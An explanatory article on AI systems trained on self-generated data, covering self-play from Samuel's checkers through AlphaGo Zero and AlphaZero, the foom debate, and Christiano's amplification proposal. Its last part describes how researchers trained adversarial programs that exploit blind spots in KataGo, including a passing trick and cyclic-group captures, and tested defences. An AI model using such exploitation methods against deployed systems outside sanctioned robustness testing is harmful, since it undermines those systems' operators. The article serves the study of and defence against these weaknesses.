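# AI systems that generate training data for AI: what self-play and model-made data can teach, and whether people can understand the results

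## How a model could learn from data it made itself

Most AI systems learn from records of what people did or measured, such as labelled photographs, books and the games of strong players. Others learn from data that an AI system made. In self-play, a system generates its experience by playing or working against copies of itself. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves in the board game Go. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), calls it "arguably the strongest player in history". The broader term, synthetic data, covers any training data that comes from a model instead of from people or measurement. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, want synthetic data partly because expert human data is expensive. Another reason, which Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement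 of Large Language Models*, is that human feedback may stop being informative once a model is about as good as the people giving it.

### Networks, training and the game of Go

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is also a set of numbers, which might represent pixels, words or the pieces on a board. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total and passes the result on. The last layer of units produces the output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to a target. The examples used in training are called training data.

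In supervised learning, every input comes with the right answer, and training adjusts the network towards it. In reinforcement learning, the system instead acts and receives only a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The reward often comes late. A board game may run for a hundred moves before anyone wins, and the training method then has to determine which of those moves deserve credit.

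A language model usually learns in stages. During pretraining, it processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Later training makes it more useful, partly through supervised learning on example answers and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that an automatic check accepts. A model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, or to each possible move in a game.

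In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture an opposing group and remove it from the board by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A beginner can learn these rules in minutes, but a program can't feasibly search every line of play. The first four moves alone can be played in more than 16 billion ways, and Hassabis puts the number of possible positions at 10¹⁷⁰. A program also can't stop the search early and just count stones, because the count in the middle of a game is a poor guide to who is winning.

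### Why copying itself teaches a model nothing

Suppose a language model writes a million pages, and a successor learns to predict those pages in the same way that models learn from human text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out what the best possible successor looks like. Write Q for the old model's distribution over texts and R for the new one's. The new model's average error on the old model's pages is

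H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's writing is, and the new model doesn't affect it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model departs from the old one. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best successor is an exact copy. If the old model gives the wrong year for a battle seven times in ten, an exact copy does the same.

A model that trains on its own samples as it generates them does no better. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that the expected change in the weights is exactly zero when the samples come from the current model and nothing filters them. Each sampled answer changes the weights to make that answer more likely. Rare answers are sampled less often than common ones but cause larger changes, so the changes cancel out on average. Random variation in the samples still moves the weights,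 but in no useful direction. Over many generations, this drift can gradually remove rare content and then reduce quality, which researchers call model collapse.

Behind both results stands a general theorem, the data processing inequality: no processing of data can add information about the thing the data came from. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write it for training as

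I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Here X is whatever makes answers correct, D is the training data and Z is the trained model. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem assumes that the training process has no access to X except through D. Randomness inside the process doesn't help, because random numbers carry no information about X. When a model writes all the data for its successor, the successor can hold no more information about the task than the model did.

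This argument seems to prove too much. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero, the more general program that followed AlphaGo Zero, as its puzzle case. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, and AlphaZero uses no human games, yet training produces a superhuman player whose network takes up megabytes. The puzzle is where the contents of that network came from.

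They answer that Shannon's measure of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone, and would have nothing left to learn. Real players and networks can't do that calculation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, decrypting a message adds no information, because unlimited computation could always break the code. But decryption makes the message usable for people with ordinary reading skills, to whom the encrypted version is close to worthless.

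Xu and colleagues describe their measure of usable information as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but denies any violation, arguing that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The inequality is a theorem about Shannon's measure of information, and it still holds. Usable information is a different quantity that depends on what the reader can compute, so processing can increase it.

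The amount a model can learn from the data doesn't go up automatically, though. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, here 64, with a fixed rule that turns each cell on or off based on its own previous state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the models mastered the task quickly because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, the error kept falling as training went on. The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced data with much to learn.

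### Where the added value can come from

Model-made data can gain value from four sources: extra computation (such as search), a verifier, a different or stronger model, and new information from the outside world. Working systems often combine several.

Extra computation is the least obvious of these, because it seems to add nothing new. A network can propose a move instantly, but a program that uses the same network to look ahead through possible continuations will usually find a better one. Training on the better moves improves the network's instant proposals, so the next round of search starts from better proposals. AlphaGo Zero was trained this way. Although the search only works out consequences of the rules, the network could not produce those consequences before.

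A verifier is anything that checks whether an output is correct, such as the rules of a game, an answer key, a program's tests or a proof checker. If a model solves a problem in two attempts out of ten, training it on all ten attempts produces an expected change of zero, but training it on only the two that passed makes correct answers more likely. Li and colleagues describe this as exploring and then selecting: random sampling produces varied attempts, and the verifier provides the information about which to keep. In their version of the inequality, the ceiling rises by exactly the amount of information about the task that the verifier's signal adds to the data.

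That holds only while the verifier stays independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether chatbot answers met a user's requirements. In one variant, the model had to guess the requirements and then learn from its own earlier verdicts. The answers stayed the same from round to round, but the model accepted fewer each time and ended up rejecting nearly all of them, although each critique looked plausible on its own. They report this from ongoing work and give no figures, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Games avoid this problem because the winning condition never changes. Zenil and colleagues regard open-ended science as the hard case because a system would have to improve its own tests as it went.

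A second model can help simply because it is different. A teacher model's answers may contain facts and skills that are new to the student, even if others already have them. The term "self-improvement" can hide this outside help. Yang and colleagues define it as improvement without continuous human supervision, and their definition explicitly allows teacher models and verifiers.

A model can also learn from the world, through measurements, experiments and conversations with users. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model gets without any such data. One small network wrote short computer programs, and another learned to predict the bytes that those programs output. The first network earned reward for output that extended what the predictor had recently been able to learn. Neither network trained on any natural data, yet the predictor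 got steadily better at predicting real text, images and music as the amount of computing grew. It improved much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed random source with no such reward.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by dividing what data can teach into two parts. The first is structure, such as copying and nesting, which turns up in many kinds of data and which computation can supply. The second is facts about one particular world, such as the year of a battle, which have to come from that world and not from program output. The researchers used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings, and their networks had fewer than 25 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Whether the trend continues in large models is an open question.

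### Checkers in the 1950s, backgammon in the 1990s

Programs were learning from data they made themselves decades before AlphaGo Zero. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) showed that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of 16 features, drawn from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. It learned by finding good weights for these features.

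For self-play, Samuel set up two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. Usually after three defeats, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

Alpha still needed a target to adjust towards, and there was no teacher, so Samuel took the target from look-ahead. A score based on positions several moves ahead is more reliable than a direct score of the current position, so the program changed its weights to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score. It was turning extra computation into training data nearly sixty years before AlphaGo Zero. Samuel also saw that a formula could match its target perfectly and still be useless. For example, a formula that merely counted the squares on the board would give the same score now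 and ten moves later. To prevent this, Samuel did not let the program change one term, the difference in pieces between the two sides. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have learned to play better give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose all your pieces.

The first series of tests lasted 28 games. Alpha played extremely poorly in the first seven, but by the end it was playing almost as well as "a better-than-average player". Learning was erratic, and after 28 games the program still couldn't win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. A later version was much stronger, but Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay checkers masters.

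Self-play produced a far better player in backgammon. Two players race their checkers along a track according to the dice, and a player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates the likely result from any position. The network began with random weights and picked the moves for both sides, always choosing the one with the best estimate. After each move, training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one. After the last move, it shifted the final estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, the results came to influence the estimates for closing positions first, then those for earlier ones, back to the opening. The network played its early games very badly, and they could last thousands of moves, while human games take 50 or 60.

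Tesauro could compare his self-taught networks with Neurogammon, an earlier program that had learned from recorded expert games. A network whose only input was the raw position of the checkers played as well as Neurogammon after 200,000 games against itself. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed board features to the input, and the result, TD-Gammon, played better than every earlier backgammon program. Human knowledge thus helped by describing the board to the network, but the training used no expert moves. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Because of the luck of the dice, that was too few games to show which of two such close players was better. But Kit Woolsey, one of the game's most respected analysts, studied dozens of TD-Gammon's games and rated its judgment of positions far above his own.

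Human experts also changed their openings. For 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The checker is exposed there, but if the opponent doesn't hit it, it soon becomes part of a strong block. TD-Gammon's estimates favoured "splitting" the two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23. In 1992 Robertie published an article with TD-Gammon's rollouts of the two plays, and splitting came out ahead. A rollout plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the results. The rollouts were also model-made data, since TD-Gammon moved for both sides, but tournaments gave players a check that did not depend on the program. A few leading players tried splitting in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared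 from competition.

Tesauro attributed the program's success partly to the dice, which forced it into positions it would not otherwise have reached. Without dice, self-play can get stuck in a small part of the game and produce a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go, so Tesauro expected a self-taught program for a game like Go to need an artificial source of randomness. TD-Gammon's network had also started by learning simple rules, such as that exposed pieces are bad, and those alone were enough to beat typical beginners. In chess and Go, a piece's value depends much more on the pieces around it, so Tesauro guessed that a network starting from such simple rules might play substantially worse than a beginner.

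## How AlphaGo Zero produced games better than its own instincts

AlphaGo Zero mastered Go starting from random play. It made one big change from TD-Gammon, which picked each move directly from its network's estimates. AlphaGo Zero instead looked ahead before every move and played what the search favoured. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then trained the network to propose those moves without searching (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

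### From a position to a move

The network takes as input the current position, the seven positions before it and whose turn it is. It outputs a pair, (p, v). The policy, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value, v, ranges from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win. A value of 0.4 means that player wins about 70% of the time.

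Monte Carlo tree search uses both parts. The tree starts at the current position and branches with each possible move. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers:

- P, the probability that the network's policy gave the move
- N, how many simulations have tried it
- Q, the average value of the positions that those simulations reached

A simulation starts at the top of the tree and keeps taking the move with the highest Q + U, where

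U = k · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The bonus U is large for moves with a high P and few visits, so the search follows the network's proposals at first and then increasingly follows the results of its simulations.

When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it stops. The network evaluates the new position once, and the program goes back along the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q. Earlier Go programs also evaluated positions by playing fast games from there to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses v instead, unless a simulation reaches the end of the game, when the rules give the exact result.

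After 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds, each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability. The list of these probabilities is called π. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that there are only three moves and 100 simulations:

| Move | Network's prior, P | Visits, N | Search probability, π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 70 | 0.7 |

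The network rated C last, but the search made it the favourite. The formula gives a rough idea of how much better C looked. With k set to 1, the bonuses after 100 visits are 0.29 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.01 for C. The search always visits the move with the highest total next, so the totals approach each other over time, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) illustrates. For the totals to be about equal, C's average value must be roughly 0.27 above A's and 0.26 above B's, which is about 13 percentage points more chance of winning.

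### What one game teaches the network

The program plays both sides in this way until both pass, one side resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. The rules then determine the winner. For each position in the game, z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Every position thus becomes a training example with two targets, π for the policy and z for the value. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

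l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. If the program wins 70% of its games from a certain kind of position, z averages 0.4 there, and the squared error is smallest when v is also 0.4.

The second term is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the network's policy predicts the search's. In the example it is

−(0.2 log 0.6 + 0.1 log 0.3 + 0.7 log 0.1) ≈ 1.83

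Training can lower this to about 0.80, when the network gives the three moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The remaining 0.80 is the unpredictability of π. The value before training is the sum H(Q) + D(Q‖R) from the argument about copying, with H at 0.80 and D at 1.03. Copying leaves D at zero, but search makes the target different from the network's own output, which gives the network something to learn.

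The third term penalises large weights. It discourages the network from memorising individual games.

The policy term doesn't depend on who won the game. A simpler method would make all the winner's moves more likely, including blunders, and all the loser's moves less likely. AlphaGo Zero instead has a separate target for every move, even in games it lost. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, contrasts this with language models. A model's answer can run to more than 100,000 tokens, and simple reinforcement learning has to infer which of them helped from a single result at the end.

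Self-play and training ran at the same time. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best network generated new games in batches of 25,000, and training used the most recent 500,000 games.

Tesauro had expected a self-taught Go program to need an artificial source of randomness, and AlphaGo Zero has two. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picks moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them. After that, it always plays the most visited move. It also mixes the network's priors with random noise at the start of each search, in a ratio of three to one. The search may therefore try any legal move, though it can still drop the move if the results are bad.

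### Why search improves the policy

The search probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the raw network does, and Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain why. They prove that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

q·y − λ·D(p‖y)

where q is the list of the search's value estimates. The first part is the average value of the moves that y would choose. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's policy p, and its weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations. With little searching the result stays near the network's proposals, and with a lot of searching the estimated values dominate.

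The best y can't have a lower average value than p, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option and carries no penalty. In the three-move example, going from the priors to the search probabilities raises the average value by about 0.16.

But these are the search's own estimates. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search will steer towards it, and training will teach the policy to do the same. The final score corrects this. When the program plays into the overrated positions, it loses more often than v predicted, and training lowers v. Samuel had to anchor his scoring formula by hand, but in AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go provide the anchor by determining who won. This works even at the start, when v is meaningless, because a game between two random players still has a winner. However, the correction only reaches positions that come up in play, and z records who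 won between two copies of the current program, which may differ from the result of perfect play.

The method also needs enough simulations. If there are few compared with the number of legal moves, the search may never visit a good move, and then the training target contains no evidence for it. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution of the formula. Their variant outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations.

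### Three days, then forty

The first run took about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours, the program was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups alive. AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly late to learn the ladder, a chasing capture that can run across the whole board and is one of the first things people learn. After 36 hours, its rating passed that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At 72 hours, the two programs played a match with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

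The second run used a network with twice as many blocks of layers and generated 29 million games over 40 days. This version beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also held a tournament at five seconds a move to rate all the versions on one Elo scale. They included results from the matches against human champions in the rating calculation, because ratings based only on games between AlphaGo versions are unrealistically high.

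| Program | Training data | Earlier result against people | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | None | 5,185 |
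| The same network without search | Self-play only | None | 3,055 |

The last two rows differ by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Yet the raw network's rating is close to that of AlphaGo Fan, a complete system that searched using 176 graphics processors. Training had taught the network much of what the searches found, and searching during play still made it much stronger.

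### Would human games have helped?

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the program, attributes its strength mainly to the new training algorithm, which freed it from "the limits of human knowledge". The program's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence for that, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. To measure the effect of the design, DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the new design and algorithm but started from human games. It also kept some hand-made features, so its defeat by AlphaGo Zero has more than one possible cause.

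For comparison, DeepMind trained a control network with the same design as the three-day run's network to predict the next move and the winner in human games. On professional games, the control matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after the three-day run and 51.3% after the 40-day run. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

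The control was better at playing like people, which is a different skill from winning. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who did not work on the project, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) that a system trained to imitate people can at best become a good imitator and will miss insights that people never had.

It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of professional games. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network did, but their appendix lists a larger error for it (0.207) than for the three-day AlphaGo Zero (0.177). The experiment shows only that self-play beat imitation alone, and does not rule out a benefit from starting with human games and then switching to self-play.

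### The same loop in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the method independently and called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A tree search, the slow "expert", finds good moves. A neural network, the fast "apprentice", learns to imitate them and then guides the next search. The three researchers published a first version of their paper after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it appeared.

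They studied Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. They used a small board and roughly a hundred-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's training computation, and they tested the steps of the loop one at a time.

In the first comparison, one network learned only which move the search had chosen, and another learned the full distribution of the search's visits across moves. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Unlike a single chosen move, visit counts show when two moves are nearly equally good, so that confusing them does little harm.

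With more data, the apprentice network caught up with the 10,000-simulation search it had learned to imitate, winning 87 of 162 games against it without any look-ahead. When this network guided the search, the new search beat the old one in 97% of games. Doubling the old search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. As the loop continued, later apprentices comfortably outperformed the searches from earlier in training.

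The first expert was a plain tree search with no neural network or knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. The finished program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both used 10,000 simulations a move, and 59% when MoHex used ten times as many. Anthony and colleagues did not claim to have the best Hex program, because a newer MoHex, about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board, was not available for a match.

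### Chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero had a few features that suited Go. For example, it treated rotated and reflected boards as equivalent, which multiplied its training data by eight. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed this in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) and called the result AlphaZero. They also changed the value estimate to allow for draws and dropped the test that a new network had to pass before it could generate games. The settings were the same for all three games, except for the exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the training steps.

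AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. In chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion program with an evaluation formula that experts had refined by hand. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo.

AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than its opponents, about 60,000 a second against Stockfish's 60 million. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time. A good policy lets a search skip most of the moves that a hand-built program has to examine.

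Training lasted nine hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 13 days for Go. It was this fast because 5,000 TPUs generated games in parallel. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games alone. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40, and that a few thousand dollars of rented computing is now enough for a project that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

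### What made Go favourable

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they gave AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, and the shape of the board and its symmetries. Because the rules determine exactly which position follows from each move, the program has a perfect simulator and can try out moves using only computation. A robot or a chemist usually has to carry out an action to learn what happens.

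Human players often stop before the last borders are settled, then agree on which stones are lost. A program can't rely on such an agreement, so AlphaGo Zero also trained with an exact scoring method, Tromp–Taylor, which gives a definite result for any final position.

Self-play also gives the program an equally strong opponent at every stage. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, and so can't learn from the results which positions are better. A copy of the program improves as the program does, so either side can win and the result still depends on the moves.

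Few practical problems have all of these advantages. DeepMind suggested protein folding and the search for new materials as possible uses. Computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine (2018) that he was not sure AlphaZero's ideas "generalize readily".

### The 2017 argument about AI in general

Within days of the announcement, AlphaGo Zero became evidence in an older debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the economist Robin Hanson. They had argued over whether one AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the basic design of a system.

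In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that the result favoured his side over Hanson's. DeepMind had discarded centuries of accumulated Go knowledge, which was supposed to be hard to replace, and the program got better. A single laboratory had done this with a simple system, without buying components from a wider market. In about two years, computer Go had gone from no program coming close to beating a professional to clear superiority over humans, even though no AI was redesigning itself. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. Hanson's side could still argue that the real world contains many facts that an AI can't learn quickly, but Yudkowsky wanted them to state that assumption openly so that people could watch for evidence against it.

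Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computers have long had such tools, including sorting and linear regression, and each gives superhuman performance on some narrow tasks. Most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity takes most of the effort. The foom question is about ability across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy, so one capable system built mainly around a single tool is little evidence either way. The complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be better evidence.

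Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about Go than about whether it is representative of other tasks. Hanson was right that success in a game with a perfect simulator reveals little about tasks without one. But later language models make Yudkowsky's point about simple designs look stronger. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post years afterwards, Daniel Kokotajlo said that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat more specialised systems with a simple, standard architecture and a lot of computing power. Those models also offer some support for Hanson, since they learned from an enormous body of human writing, while AlphaGo Zero used no such accumulated knowledge.

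*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes tree search as amplification because it calls a weak policy many times to reach a better decision than the policy could make alone. Training then teaches the policy to reach that decision directly. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), proposed replacing tree search with other kinds of amplification, such as breaking a question into parts and answering each one. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people care about, and nobody knows how to write one. If a system started out close to aligned, and each round of amplification preserved that, repeated amplification and training could make it more capable without such a reward.

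Christiano acknowledged that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, so the plan needs an amplification method that does. Readers also objected that the training step could introduce unsafe behaviour, and that a question-answering system has no outside check on its answers comparable to the result of a Go game. OpenAI later described a version in which people supply some of the missing guidance by breaking tasks slightly too hard for the current system into pieces it can solve. The combined solutions become the system's next training data.

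## What self-play leaves out of its own training data

A self-play program learns from the positions reached in its own games. If it misjudges a rare kind of position, its opponent will usually fail to punish the mistake, because the opponent is a copy that misjudges the position too. KataGo, an open-source Go program that beats top professionals, had this kind of weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo in almost every game.

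### KataGo

After DeepMind published AlphaZero, David Wu, a programmer and amateur Go player, built KataGo, which learns through the same loop of search and self-play. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview, Wu explains that DeepMind had deliberately avoided Go-specific improvements to keep its research simple. That left plenty of easy gains for others. For example, each layer of AlphaZero's convolutional network combined information only from nearby points, so information took many layers to cross the board. Wu added a mechanism that gathers information from the whole board in a single layer.

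KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each of the board's 361 points when the game ends. This gives it much more to learn from each game than the winner alone.

KataGo needed 513 GPU-days of training (the work of one graphics processor over 513 days) to beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two earlier Go programs of the same type. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Volunteers now donate computing power to train KataGo, and the project reports 106 million training games in its current run.

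### The coverage problem

The final score can correct a wrong value estimate only if the misjudged position comes up in a game and the opponent exploits the mistake.

In Go, Black may be able to capture a large white group with a long series of good moves. If the network rates the group as safe, its policy gives those moves low probabilities and the search rarely visits them. Black uses the same network, so it plays elsewhere. The group survives to the end of the game, and the result matches the wrong estimate. AlphaGo Zero's random noise helps little because it makes the search try odd single moves, while the capture needs many precise moves in a row.

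A famous problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection, *Igo Hatsuyōron* 120, shows how much the missing positions matter. Its whole-board fight includes a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture at any time but must leave alone until the right moment. Ordinary games almost never contain anything like it. *Updates and a New Run*, Jane Street's progress report on KataGo, states that, as far as the developers know, all earlier programs almost completely failed to understand the problem. Wu then used the same method to train a version of KataGo on games that started from this position, and within a week it was finding interesting moves that Wu had not seen in other analyses.

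### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's mistakes by training an adversary to exploit them. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When it looked ahead, its own network proposed its moves, but KataGo's policy network supplied the replies. The search therefore favoured moves that worked against KataGo, even if a good player would have refuted them. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

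An adversary with random weights would lose nearly every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary won through a scoring technicality. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, KataGo received no points for that territory. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

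They repeated the training against this patched version, and the new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's judgment of the game itself. It leads KataGo to build a cyclic group, a chain of stones that forms a closed loop, with some of the adversary's stones inside. The adversary then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses one move before the capture.

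The table gives the results against the unpatched KataGo. A visit is roughly the same as a simulation in AlphaGo Zero, and the adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence.

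Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Since amateurs can beat the adversary, its wins reveal weaknesses in KataGo rather than greater overall skill at Go.

The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search was still predicting KataGo's replies in those games, so the weakness is more widespread than the low win rates imply. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that head start would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat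 Leela Zero, and other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

### Why loops cause trouble

Go players call the empty points next to a group its liberties. If the group encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, the opponent can't fill both and the group is safe. To judge a group, a network has to estimate how many eyes and liberties the group has.

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that networks learn a shortcut, something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up eyes and liberties until the stones run out. If the group forms a loop, the stones never run out, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and judge the group much safer than it is. Wu calls this description an oversimplification, and nobody has yet found the procedure inside a network, but it would explain why self-play doesn't correct the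 error. Wu estimates that the shortcut works on more than 99.9% of data from natural games. Even where it should fail, the group often survives, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method.

### Three attempts at a defence

After the attack became public, Wu added cyclic positions to KataGo's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether new adversaries could beat the improved KataGo and two other defences.

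One idea was an arms race in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other was to replace the convolutional network, since Wu had suggested that its local processing might cause the error. They trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network in which every part of the board can use information directly from every other part. It reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

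| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
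| Nine-round arms race | The same separately trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

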